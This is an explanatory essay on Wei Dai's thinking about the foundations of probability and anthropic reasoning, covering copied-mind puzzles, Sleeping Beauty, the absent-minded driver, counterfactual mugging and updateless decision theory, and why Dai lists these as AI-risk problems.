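# Wei Dai on the foundations of probability and anthropic reasoning

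## The entry on Dai's list and the question behind it

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that you exist as an observer of a certain kind. It challenges the idea of probability because it requires probabilities about who, where or when you are, as well as the usual ones about what the world is like. Wei Dai, a computer engineer best known for work on cryptography and digital money, has written about this problem since 1997, mostly on mailing lists and the discussion forum LessWrong.

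On 9 November 2025, Dai published a list of problems in AI risk after spending years trying to make them understandable to others. The list has four groups: philosophical problems, problems with specific philosophical and alignment ideas, dangers from how human nature and AI design interact, and questions of strategy. "Probability theory" comes first in the philosophical group, followed by decision theory, the possibility of influencing universes far larger than our own, how bargaining interacts with uncertainty about mathematics, metaethics (what moral claims are, and whether any are true) and metaphilosophy (what philosophy is and how to do it well).

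The entry consists of those two words and a link. In writing on the subject, Dai keeps returning to two questions. The first is what a probability means when you do not know which person, copy or moment you are. The second is where the weights you put on possible worlds come from, before you have seen any evidence. The same list names three proposed answers as ideas with problems. Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction that favours worlds a short computer program could produce. UDASSA extends that preference to single moments of experience. Updateless decision theory, or UDT, drops the usual practice of revising the weights on worlds as evidence comes in. Dai proposed UDT and is usually credited with UDASSA.

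### Weights on worlds

Probability works well enough for everyday questions, such as whether it will rain this afternoon. A possible world is philosophers' term for one complete way everything could be, over all of time. In some possible worlds it rains this afternoon, and in others it stays dry. A credence is how strongly someone believes something, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. One can picture a person's credence in rain as the share of weight they put on the rainy worlds. Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, starts from this picture and asks what the weights mean.

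Suppose a person puts 20 of 100 units of weight on rain and 80 on a dry afternoon. This is the prior, the credences the person holds before taking the evidence into account. Strictly, a prior comes before all evidence, and these 20 units already reflect a lifetime of weather. The person then looks out and sees dark clouds, which go with 18 of the 20 rainy units and 12 of the 80 dry ones. Bayesian updating rules out what the evidence excludes, here the 70 units with a bright sky, and rescales the rest. Of the 30 units left, 18 are rainy, so the credence in rain rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

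Whether to take an umbrella also depends on how bad each outcome would be. Let carrying the umbrella cost 3 points whatever the weather, and let a soaking cost 10. The expected utility of an action is the sum of its good and bad outcomes, each multiplied by the credence in it:

Take the umbrella: 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × (−3) = −3
Leave it at home: 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 0 = −6

So you take the umbrella, though at the earlier credence of 0.2 leaving it would have been better (−2 versus −3). Many people who think about decisions mathematically regard this rule as the most fundamentally correct way to choose, and *The Bayesian mindset* points to a large academic literature of proofs supporting it.

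The person could also have decided the night before by choosing a policy, which is a rule fixed in advance that assigns one action to each set of situations you cannot tell apart. Two possible policies are taking the umbrella only on dark mornings and never taking it. Using the prior alone, the dark-mornings policy has an expected utility of −1.1, because it carries a 30 percent chance of losing 3 points for the umbrella and a 2 percent chance of getting soaked under a bright sky. Never taking the umbrella comes to −2 and always taking it to −3. Planning ahead therefore leads to the same choice as updating in the morning. In some of the cases that led Dai to UDT, the two methods lead to different choices.

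Indexical uncertainty is not knowing who, where or when you are in a world, even if you know everything else about that world. Suppose our umbrella owner wakes from a fever beside a complete and accurate record of the week's weather, including the days still to come. The record shows rain on Tuesday and none on Wednesday, but the owner has no idea which of the two days it is, and so still cannot decide whether to take the umbrella. Only one possible world is left, and both mornings happen in it. A credence of 0.5 in "today is Tuesday" therefore cannot be a share of the weight on possible worlds, and it needs another interpretation.

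The problem gets harder when the number of people or moments varies from world to world, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a coin toss determines whether a sleeper wakes once or twice. The question of how the coin landed is then tied to the question of which waking this is. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Dai (2009) suspected that the standard theory of choice might not apply to such situations at all. Under the Axiom of Independence, one of the assumptions behind expected utility, if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a gamble that includes A to the same gamble with B in its place. Dai thought that this made sense when the probabilities are about the state of the world, but that it did not seem to when they are indexical. Dai had searched the web for the two terms in the title together, found nothing, and asked the forum whether that meant a discovery or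 a mistake.

Even the forecast of rain raises a difficulty, because the calculation took the first 20 units for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) opens with Bertrand Russell's 1929 remark that nobody has "the slightest notion" what probability means. David Matolcsi (2026) reviews the usual answers in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, a post that builds partly on Dai's work. A 10 percent chance of rain does not describe any tangible fact about tomorrow. Counting similar days in the past might work for rain, but not for a one-off event such as the end of a particular war. If credences are purely personal, like a taste for vanilla ice cream, nobody can fault a man who gives even odds that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. Matolcsi thinks that man has made a mistake, but explaining the mistake requires some standard for the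 weights people start from, and Matolcsi finds serious problems with every formal standard available.

### From copied minds to decision theory

None of this began with AI. In September 1997 Dai had just joined the Extropians mailing list, whose members liked to discuss radical future technology, and Dai (1997), in *copying related probability question*, put an experiment to them. A volunteer takes a sleeping pill, and the experimenter tosses a fair coin. On heads the experimenter makes an exact duplicate of the sleeper, puts the two in identical rooms and wakes both. On tails there is no duplicate, and the volunteer wakes in one of those rooms alone. Nobody who wakes can tell whether they are the original or the copy. Dai saw two sets of answers that might be right:

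| Question to the person who wakes | Answers A | Answers B |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that you are the copy? | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| How likely is it that the coin landed heads? | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| You now learn that you are the original. How likely is heads? | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), later a founding figure of AI safety, replied the next day in favour of A. He argued that the coin was fair and waking up gives no information about how it landed, so the credence in heads should stay at 1/2. Half of that credence goes to being the copy, which gives 1/4.

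Dai preferred B. Another member, Hal Finney, had supported it by counting people, since over many repetitions the copying produces extra people who have seen the coin land that way. Dai did not trust this method, even though it favoured B, because the long-run counts would change radically if the experimenter killed every copy at the end of each run, but the right answers on waking should stay the same.

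Dai's follow-up message of 21 September 1997 gives a different argument. In its first version, you wake and someone tells you that you are the original, but that a coin toss during the night decided whether to make a duplicate of you. In the second, the toss decided whether to make a brain scan on a computer, and in the third, whether to boil a glass of water. Dai argued that you should give heads a credence of 1/2 in each version, because an unseen rearrangement of matter somewhere else gives you no evidence about the coin. The volunteer who has just learned "you are the original" knows exactly as much as you do in the first version, so "heads and original" must be as likely as "tails and original". Given heads, you are as likely to be the copy as the original, so "heads and copy" is as likely as "heads and original". The three cases are therefore equally likely, which gives a credence of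 1/3 in being the copy and 2/3 in heads.

Oddly, the volunteer then says 1/2 before falling asleep and 2/3 on waking, without having seen the coin. Dai admitted this but answered that A does no better. Suppose the copying is slightly imperfect, so that the original can tell on waking that they are the original. Under A, that person says 1/2 at night and 1/3 in the morning. Either way, somebody's credence changes for no visible reason. The ordinary rule of updating doesn't easily settle which view is better, because it covers how to rule out worlds but not how to count the people in them.

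Dai soon extended the question from two rooms to all of reality. In the announcement of the "everything" mailing list, Dai (1998) invited people to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. The suggested topics included what prior one should have for the universe one is in, and whether, before observing anything, one should expect there to be many observers, perhaps infinitely many. According to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, the proposal that others later named UDASSA seems to date from a January 1999 message to that list. By September 2007 Dai was posting arguments against the same family of ideas.

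Anthropic reasoning needs a reference class, the group of observers among whom you count yourself, and nobody had a good way to choose one. In *no need for anthropic reasoning*, Dai (2001) imagined an oracle with no consciousness, which most proposals would leave out of the class. The oracle pursues a goal, such as social welfare, by answering people's questions. It first looks for all the significant instances of itself, across all possible worlds, that are about to answer the same question. It never has to settle which of them it is. Dai's post introducing UDT followed in August 2009.

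Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*, from June 2012, gives ten of those problems. The first is Sleeping Beauty and the second is indexical uncertainty in general. Later entries include how to decide anything if all possible worlds exist, and the worry that the universe might contain processes no computer could reproduce. A commenter complained that philosophers overrate the relevance of their puzzles to people who build things. Dai replied that the interest was mostly philosophical to begin with. Dai had "no interest in AI at all" at the time of the 1997 post, and was wondering how human beings would handle probabilities once minds could be copied.

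### Why Dai wants AI developers to know of it

The case for bringing such puzzles to AI developers came later, and Dai stated it most generally a few days before the 2025 list. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can readily understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI while a problem they understand remains open, but they may well release one despite a problem they have never noticed. Solving a legible problem therefore removes an obstacle to release and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Dai concludes that such work can have low or even negative expected value, whereas making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Dai had repeatedly asked for more philosophers in AI safety, yet felt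 bad on hearing that Joe Carlsmith was joining the AI company Anthropic to work on alignment. The idea came to Dai on waking, as an explanation of this puzzling reaction.

One commenter said the argument relies on "the halt assumption", that powerful people will stop if they can see that problems remain. The commenter was sceptical, citing the Pentagon's announcement of a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident with Grok, the company's chatbot. The objection is serious because both halves of the argument need the assumption. If leaders release their systems regardless, solving a legible problem does not hasten release and explaining an obscure one does not delay it. Dai has suggested that the most important illegible problem may be that decision makers do not realise they should not go by the legible problems alone. Teaching them this would be worthwhile,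 but it too would work only on people who are prepared to stop.

In *On the purposes of decision theory research*, Dai (2019) thinks that any AI that might become superintelligent must be able to find and fix the flaws in its own way of deciding. Dai includes anthropic reasoning in decision theory as a related puzzle, and does not expect human research in the foreseeable future to solve decision theory well enough for people to install the solution in a machine. A reader asked why researchers could not simply check that an AI was free of such flaws. Dai answered that nobody has a formal definition of a flaw, and that a definition might itself contain one, so researchers could never rule out a remaining flaw, however long they searched.

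Dai would rather work on how to get an AI to do philosophy well than on the philosophical problems themselves, just as someone who must factor a large number does better to look for an algorithm than to attack the number directly. Dai also guesses that a philosophical method has less need to be exactly right at the start than a decision theory does, because a reasoner whose method is roughly right may be able to correct the remaining errors. Humans plausibly have a good enough philosophical method already, but they clearly do not have a good enough decision theory. Another reader thought this plan was circular, since we would need a safe AI to solve the problem and a solution to build the safe AI. Dai replied, in effect, that the alternatives are worse. Dai would prefer the world to hold off building such systems until people had researched every aspect of their safety, but did not think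 this feasible.

Dai (2019) tried to recruit help in *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*. Decision theory comes first on that list and probability has no heading of its own, so probability's place at the top in 2025 is new. In the discussion below the list, Dai gave a reason to expect trouble, that advanced AI will probably speed up other kinds of intellectual progress more than it speeds up philosophy. A few philosophers told Dai they had found the list useful, but about six years later Dai knew of no concrete follow-up. Dai now asks philosophers to explain such problems to AI researchers and decision makers rather than trying to solve the problems directly, which is very hard.

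*Can AI do philosophy?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that has also interviewed Dai on the subject, is more hopeful about AI. It gives three reasons: philosophy needs no laboratory and so could move fast, superintelligent systems could devise clever ways to produce philosophically able ones, and a machine could plausibly imitate whatever lets humans know things about philosophy. The third reason is the strongest, but it requires knowing what to imitate. In 1997 two capable people considered the same problem about a coin and two rooms and reached opposite answers, and no experiment could have shown either of them to be wrong. An AI trained on their exchange could learn to argue fluently for both sides. Dai has also warned that it is much easier to make an AI appear philosophically competent than to make it so.

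Partly for that reason, Dai's first choice is a pause in AI development, with better AI philosophy as part of a second-best plan. In *Some of Eliezer's founder effects on the AI alignment/x-safety field*, Dai (2026) says one of the field's lasting early mistakes was the plan to win a race to build a friendly AI before someone else builds an unfriendly one. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai faults early safety researchers for paying too little attention to the possibility that the technical and philosophical problems cannot be solved in time without a long pause, possibly one lasting decades.

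A commenter on the 2025 list made an objection that applies to "Probability theory" as much as to any other item. They argued that the longer a problem has been around without anyone clearly explaining how it leads to catastrophe, the more likely it is that leaving it unsolved will do no harm. The commenter meant a catastrophe that would happen even with an AI that lets people correct it and is aligned in the ordinary sense, since such an AI could help with the remaining puzzles afterwards. The objection is fair, and the list contains no such explanation for probability. But a problem's age alone is weak evidence that it is harmless, because a problem that hardly anyone understands will attract few explanations whether or not it is dangerous. The commenter partly conceded this by proposing that people record how many hours they had spent looking for an explanation.

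Dai explained what the list is for when someone asked whether anyone outside a small circle had made progress on these problems. Dai said there had not been much, but that faster progress was not the main purpose. The list was meant to make it less likely that companies develop or deploy highly advanced AI while their leaders, government officials and voters are unaware of important problems or do not understand why they matter. By that measure, Dai thought the main weakness was a lack of reach beyond LessWrong. This only partly answers the objection, because leaders lose nothing by being unaware of a harmless problem. Whether this one is harmless depends on what a reasoner stands to lose by getting cases like the copied sleeper wrong.

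## Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver

Philosophers have mostly argued about a close relative of Dai's copying puzzle, in which the subject loses her memory instead of being copied. Elga (2000) describes it in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday; if it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it, so she cannot tell one waking from another. Beauty knows all this in advance. The puzzle is what her credence should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

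### Thirders and halfers

Thirders answer 1/3. They argue that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads. Elga also gives a derivation that does not rely on repetition. It starts from the three situations Beauty might be in: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday.

Suppose she wakes and someone tells her that the coin landed tails. The Monday and Tuesday wakings are then in the same possible world and feel identical, so she should give them equal credence. Learning "tails" only removes the heads waking and rescales her credences in the other two, so those credences must have been equal before she learned it.

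Now suppose that someone tells her instead that it is Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could toss it on Monday night, and Elga holds that this should not affect her credence. Her credence in heads should then be 1/2, because the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. So "heads and Monday" must be as likely as "tails and Monday". All three situations are therefore equally likely, and the coin lands heads in only one of them.

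David Lewis answered in 2001 with a defence of 1/2, which makes him a halfer. On Sunday Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2. She was certain that she would wake, so waking gives her no new evidence about the coin, and her credence should stay at 1/2. Lewis agreed with Elga that the two tails wakings are equally likely, so each gets a credence of 1/4.

| Beauty's credence | Elga | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
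| Heads and Monday | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tails and Monday | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Tails and Tuesday | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Heads, once she learns it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The last row is awkward for Lewis. Learning that it is Monday rules out tails and Tuesday, which had probability 1/4, so Beauty's probability of heads rises from 1/2 to (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, she now gives a 2/3 probability to heads on a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. "Double halfers" avoid this by keeping her at 1/2 both before and after she learns the day, but they have to give up ordinary Bayesian updating at that step.

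These are the two sets of answers from Dai's 1997 message with the sides of the coin swapped. Yudkowsky's answers match Lewis's, and Dai's match Elga's. Thirders must explain why Sleeping Beauty's credence changes overnight without news, the same oddity Dai admitted to in his message. Elga explains that on Sunday, which day it was had no bearing on the coin, but when she wakes it does. Her credence in heads is 1/2 if today is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and her overall credence is the weighted average. This change conflicts with the Reflection Principle, under which anyone who is certain of tomorrow's credence, and expects neither new information nor a mental lapse before then, should adopt it today. Elga takes Sleeping Beauty to be a counterexample to the principle.

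### What a bet can settle

One might hope to decide the matter with money. Let a ticket cost 40 cents and pay $1 if the coin landed heads, and let Beauty buy one every time she wakes. If only one purchase per experiment counts, the same ticket gives a different result:

| | Heads | Tails | Average per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every purchase counts | +60 cents | −80 cents | −10 cents |
| Only one purchase counts | +60 cents | −40 cents | +10 cents |

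At a price of c dollars, she gains 1 − c on heads. On tails she loses 2c if both purchases count, so she breaks even at a price of 1/3. If only one counts, she loses c and breaks even at 1/2. Her break-even price therefore matches one or the other of the two famous answers, depending only on how many tickets she pays for on tails.

*The Solution to Sleeping Beauty*, a 2024 LessWrong post, defends 1/2 and treats a bet offered at every waking as an ordinary bet on a fair coin with the stakes doubled on tails. A commenter replied that betting at every waking is the natural way to turn the problem into a bet, because the researchers also ask for Beauty's credence at every waking. That may be a good reason to count by wakings, but it is the thirders' original reason, and the bet gives it no further support.

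Both sides can bet correctly. A halfer considering the 40-cent ticket must remember that on tails she will buy it twice. Her expected result is half of +60 cents plus half of −80 cents, which is −10 cents, so she refuses. A thirder has already put 2/3 of her credence on tails, so she must count only the ticket in front of her. Her expected result is a third of +60 cents plus two thirds of −40 cents, which is about −7 cents, so she refuses too. If she also counted the second purchase, she would wrongly refuse a 30-cent ticket, which gains 5 cents per experiment on average. A bet therefore tests a credence together with a rule about which consequences to count, and it can show that the combination is bad without showing which of the two is wrong.

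### Recent arguments

The argument has continued, with thirders still the majority in print. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects to the assumption that Beauty should maximise her average winnings. If she can stake any fraction of her wealth at even odds, that rule tells her to stake all of it on tails every time, and over repeated experiments she is sure to go bankrupt. Abramowitz has her maximise the long-run growth of her wealth instead, a rule known as the Kelly criterion. If she stakes a fraction b on tails at each waking, heads multiplies her wealth by (1 − b) and tails by (1 + b)². The quantity to maximise is then:

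Per experiment, with heads at 1/2: ½ log(1 − b) + log(1 + b)
Per waking, with heads at 1/3: ⅓ log(1 − b) + ⅔ log(1 + b)

The second line is two thirds of the first, so both are highest at the same stake, b = 1/3. So far, the result favors neither halfers nor thirders. Abramowitz then lets the experimenter choose the bets and proves that a thirder who accepts only bets with a positive growth rate is safe from a Dutch book, a set of bets that look good one by one but together guarantee a loss. A halfer is not safe. Before she sleeps, the experimenter offers her a bet that doubles her wealth on tails and takes slightly more than a third of it on heads. At each waking, she is offered a bet that adds half on heads and takes slightly less than a third on tails. She accepts every bet and ends up with slightly less than she started with on heads and about 8/9 of it on tails.

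But this halfer judges each waking bet as if she would take it only once. Abramowitz's own per-experiment formula gives heads probability 1/2 and counts the tails bet twice. By that formula, the waking bet multiplies her wealth by 3/2 on heads and by about 4/9 on tails, so she turns it down. The theorem therefore applies only to a halfer who ignores the fact that she will choose again.

Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, argues that thirders confuse the weight of an event with its probability. If a game pays 1 on heads and 2 on tails, a third of the winnings come from heads, but nobody concludes that the coin lands heads a third of the time. Zhang also objects to Elga's move to a Monday-night toss. In that version, when Beauty learns that it is Monday, she can infer that the coin hasn't been tossed yet, which she can't do in the original version. Zhang therefore moves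 the toss back to Sunday and calculates a credence of 2/3 in heads once she learns the day. But the calculation assumes probabilities of 1/2 for "heads and Monday" and 1/4 for "tails and Monday", which are the numbers in dispute. It shows that Lewis's position is consistent, which few thirders would deny.

The best answer to Zhang avoids the Monday-night toss and came two years earlier, in Button, Rothschild and Spectre's *Too clever by halving* (2024). They add a second coin, which decides whether the single waking after heads falls on Monday or Tuesday. A halfer should think that the choice of day makes no difference and still say 1/2. But if Beauty learns on waking that it is Monday, this rules out only one of the possibilities she considered on Sunday, "heads, with the waking on Tuesday", which had a credence of 1/4. That leaves 1/2 for tails and 1/4 for heads, so her credence in heads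 is now 1/3. By symmetry, it is also 1/3 if she learns that it is Tuesday. If she would say 1/3 whichever day it is, she should say 1/3 before she learns the day.

A follower of Lewis could reply that on waking Beauty should give each of four situations a credence of 1/4, so that learning the day leaves heads at 1/2. This is consistent, but it means that she can't update her Sunday credences just by eliminating what she now knows to be false. Button and colleagues make that harder to accept with an example of 40,000 coins. This time Beauty wakes on both days, and for every coin that landed heads, a screen shows its number on one of the two days, chosen by a second toss. About 10,000 numbers appear each day. Of the 30,000 or so coins whose numbers do not appear, about a third landed heads, so Beauty's credence in heads for a randomly chosen one of them should be about 1/3. A halfer can insist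 that the presence of the other 39,999 coins changes the credence from 1/2 to 1/3, but it is hard to see how, since the tosses are independent.

Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, tries to refute Lewis from his own premises. Suppose that early on both days, whether or not the researchers are going to wake her, Beauty has a lucid dream in which she knows she is dreaming and can reason. She has learned nothing relevant to the coin since Sunday, so by Lewis's principle her credence in heads while dreaming is still 1/2. Some of that credence must belong to "heads and Tuesday", because she does not know the day. When the researchers wake her, she can rule that situation out, and her credence in heads falls below 1/2. If the two days are equally likely in the dream and independent of the coin, she starts with a credence of 1/4 in each of four situations, and ruling one out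 leaves her credence in heads at 1/3.

Halfers can object that she could never have learned the opposite, since nobody wakes her to tell her that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. Ackermans replies with a case in which you have no idea which day of June it is, and someone tosses a coin that will kill you in five seconds if it lands heads, unless it is 1 June. If you survive, you should be nearly certain that it landed tails, even though you could never have observed your own death. The more promising objection is that the original Beauty has no dreams, or does not reason in them, so she never holds the credence from which the argument starts. Ackermans replies that this makes her waking credence depend on something other than her evidence, because the dreamer and the dreamless sleeper know the same things once they are awake. That is a real problem for halfers, though perhaps one they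 can accept, and the argument does not affect double halfers, who already reject the kind of updating it uses.

### The absent-minded driver

Beauty cannot affect how often she wakes, so her credence, though it may be hard to determine, does not depend on what she decides. Sleeping Beauty had appeared earlier as a minor example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, by the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), who left the answer open. In their main example, the credence does depend on the decision. A man sits in a bar late at night planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and beyond both is a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and at either one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

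Suppose first that he must choose between leaving and continuing. Leaving at every exit gets him 0 and continuing gets him 1, so he plans to continue. Then he reaches an exit. Given his plan, it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving now has an expected payoff of half of 4, or 2, and he wants to leave. But if his policy is to leave at exits, he cannot have passed one already, so this must be the first, and he ought to continue.

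Letting him randomise does not help. If he continues with probability p at each exit, the plan is worth 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest at p = 2/3, with a value of 4/3. Under this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so at any exit his credence that it is the first should be 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5. He now recalculates, weighting what he can still expect from each exit by his credence that he is there:

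3/5 × [4p(1 − p) + p²] + 2/5 × [4(1 − p) + p]

This is highest at p = 1/3. The driver has learned only what he expected to learn, and his preferences have not changed, yet by this calculation he should halve his probability of continuing. If he does this at both exits, he will average a payoff of 1 instead of 4/3.

The mistake is using a credence of 3/5, which is right only for a driver who continues with probability 2/3. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 reaches the second exit less often, so his credence in being at the first should be 3/4. With that number, the same calculation gives 1/2, which changes the credence again, because the credence used to choose a policy itself depends on the policy. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* shows that 4/9 is the only probability for which the method gives back the probability it started with, and following it has an expected payoff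 of only about 1.19.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there was any paradox. Their repair is to let the driver choose only what he does at the exit in front of him, and to hold his choice at the other exit fixed. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other one. If this is the first exit, continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, and leaving is worth 0. If it is the second, continuing is worth 1 and leaving 4. With his credence of 3/5 in the first exit:

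Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5
Leave: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan, but no particular reason to keep to it either, since every probability of continuing now looks equally good to him. The repair needs the further assumption that a rational driver picks the probability that produces this tie.

In a reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein accepted this as a plausible reading of the problem, but not the only one. They asked what "mysterious psychic process" could persuade a driver that his choice now is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. The complaint is fair, because the driver will reason the same way at both exits and the repair has him ignore that fact when he compares his options.

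Dai took up the problem in September 2009, a few weeks after introducing UDT. In *the absent minded driver*, Dai asks why such capable theorists had not settled for the obvious solution, which is to remember the best plan, or work it out again at each exit, and carry it out. UDT does essentially the same in this problem. Dai found the theorists' repair more complicated than planning and in some ways worse. It can approve several choices when only one is best. If the driver cannot randomise, it approves none, because leaving looks better if he continues at the other exit and continuing looks better if he leaves there. Planning still gives a clear answer in that case, which is to continue. Dai's guesses about why the theorists preferred their repair include that planning was too simple to publish, that it seems alien to human beings, that it ignores the probability of being at the first exit,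 which intuitively ought to matter, and that the theorists were not thinking of an AI that could rewrite its own way of deciding.

In the comments, Dai wanted a general method that makes the right decisions and, if possible, also makes sense as an account of belief. UDT makes no use of the probability of being at a particular exit, so Dai wrote that "epistemically it doesn't seem very satisfying". One commenter thought this left no problem to solve, because that probability depends on the driver's decision, so he should decide first and calculate it afterwards. The driver can do this, but the probability then can't guide his decision, and it becomes unclear what someone who says 3/5 and someone who says 1/2 would be disagreeing about. It is similarly unclear what halfers and thirders disagree about, since either can place the right bets with a suitable rule for counting.

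### The 2024 exchange

*The Solution to Sleeping Beauty* argues that "today is Monday" has no well-defined probability, because probability theory divides credence among mutually exclusive outcomes. After tails, the Monday and Tuesday wakings both happen in the same run of the experiment, so they cannot be separate outcomes. On this account, Beauty can ask only whether a Monday waking happens in this experiment, which is certain, and whether a Tuesday waking does, which is equivalent to asking whether the coin landed tails. She learns nothing on waking, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

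Dai replied that a similar train of thought had been one of the routes to UDT, but had led to a stranger conclusion. In a large enough universe, everything that can happen does happen somewhere, so "I observe X" tells you only that some observer with your memories observes X, which you already knew. If indexical probabilities are meaningless, it seems you can never learn anything from observation. Dai had responded by choosing a policy instead of updating, but remained "far from satisfied with UDT, including as a solution to anthropic reasoning".

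The author expected ordinary probability theory to be enough, so Dai offered a test case. A quantum coin lands heads in some branches of reality and tails in others, and in one very small branch Beauty wakes on Tuesday despite heads. If she can ask only whether something happens at all, then heads, tails, a Monday waking and a Tuesday waking all have probability 1, which doesn't help her. The author answered that she can ask what happens in *this* branch, because branches do not affect one another, whereas Monday affects Tuesday. Dai then supposed that the experimenters seal off the two days so that nothing Beauty does on Monday can affect Tuesday, and asked why she could not similarly ask what happens in this sealed-off stretch of time.

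The author answered that sealing off the days makes no difference, because after tails the second waking always follows the first. That is true, but in Dai's example the heads and tails branches always occur together too, and the author accepted that Beauty could wonder which branch she was in. Another commenter made the same point about a person whom the experimenter copies into two rooms. The author allowed each copy to ask "which room am I in?", reasoning that the copies are separate people with no causal connection, but admitted that such cases "still feel a bit confusing to me".

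## Copied people and crowded universes

In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (June 2009), three months before taking up the absent-minded driver, Dai described a game in which it is hard to find any use for the probability of being one person rather than another. An experimenter copies you in your sleep, and the two of you wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works.

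Suppose that exactly one of the two vaccines works, and each is equally likely to be the one. You and your copy think alike, so you will press the same button. If you both press A or both press B, you succeed half the time. If you both press C, you each get a different vaccine, so you always succeed.

### Three buttons

C is clearly the right button, but it is hard to get that answer from an expected utility calculation that uses your credence of 1/2 in being the original. Pressing A gets you vaccine A, and pressing C gets you either vaccine with equal probability. Your own chance of a working vaccine is 1/2 either way, so if you count only what happens to you, the two buttons have the same expected utility. Assigning a value to "I get vaccine A" doesn't solve the problem, because that value depends on which vaccine the person in the other room has, and you would rather have B if they have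 A.

If you instead count what happens to both the original and the copy, pressing C leads to "the original gets A and the copy gets B", whichever of the two you are. If p is your credence in being the original, the chance of success is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1, which is the right answer but no longer depends on p.

Dai concluded that the Axiom of Independence fails here. Under the axiom, your preference between two outcomes should not depend on the rest of the gamble. That is plausible for ordinary uncertainty, because only one possible world is actual and the others cannot affect its value. But the original and the copy both exist, so your preference for one can depend on what the other gets. In this case, you prefer the original to get whichever of A and B the copy does not.

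One commenter turned the game into a puzzle for two strangers, who each win $100 if they press buttons for different numbers, and asked what was so interesting about it. Dai replied that game theory solves it without using a probability of being in either room, so it was unclear what such a probability means.

A reader raised a better objection in 2024. Pressing A leads to "we both get A", and pressing B leads to "we both get B". The reader pointed out that pressing C never leads to either result, so it is not a gamble between them, and preferring C is compatible with Independence. Dai thought this made sense under evidential decision theory, in which you take your choice as evidence of what your copy will do. In 2009 Dai had uncritically assumed causal decision theory, which counts only what your own choice causes. Dai now saw the vaccine game as more of an argument against causal decision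 theory than against Independence.

The original post also argued that what you do in one place can physically change what your choice achieves in another, and Dai thought this second argument might still work. In a commenter's example, you visit a room twice, and a drug erases your memory in between. Button X pays $100 with probability p on each visit. Button Y pays $150 with the same probability, but at most once. For a single press, Y is always better. If you press the same button on both visits, X pays 200p dollars on average and Y pays 150(2p − p²), so X is better whenever p is above 2/3. A defender of the axiom can correctly reply that pressing Y does not always offer a chance p of $150, since Y may already have paid. But the actual chance depends on what you do on the other visit, and the same kind of dependence arose in the absent-minded driver problem.

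### One policy for every copy

Dai's solution was to stop asking which copy is choosing. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the August 2009 post that introduced UDT, treats an agent as a program whose input is everything the agent remembers and perceives, and whose output is what the agent does. Possible worlds are programs too, and a world with two copies of you runs your program twice on the same input, so whatever you choose happens in both places. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 post by Vladimir Slepnev, summarizes this as "You're all your copies at once." To choose, you give each world a fixed weight, work out how it would go for each possible output, and pick the output with the highest expected utility.

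The vaccine game involves two worlds, one where A works and one where B works, each with a weight of 1/2. Output A succeeds only in the first, output B only in the second, and output C in both. Neither person needs to know who they are.

A UDT agent can ignore worlds in which nobody ever receives its present input, because its choice makes no difference there, but it never updates the weights. This often leads to the same behaviour as updating, as it did with the umbrella. In Dai's example, an AI must predict each draw from an urn with five red and five white balls. If the first ball is red, the AI should give the same answer as a Bayesian, a 4/9 chance that the next ball is red, because that answer earns the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out.

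The methods part ways in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $100. On tails it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. Someone who updates sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. A UDT agent compares policies by the prior:

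Pay when asked: 1/2 × (−$100) + 1/2 × $10,000 = $4,950
Refuse: $0

A UDT agent pays because, before the toss, it would have wanted to be someone who pays, and it continues to act on that judgment. One commenter on Dai's June post thought you should keep the money, because the game is over and you can no longer win anything. That accurately describes the situation after the toss.

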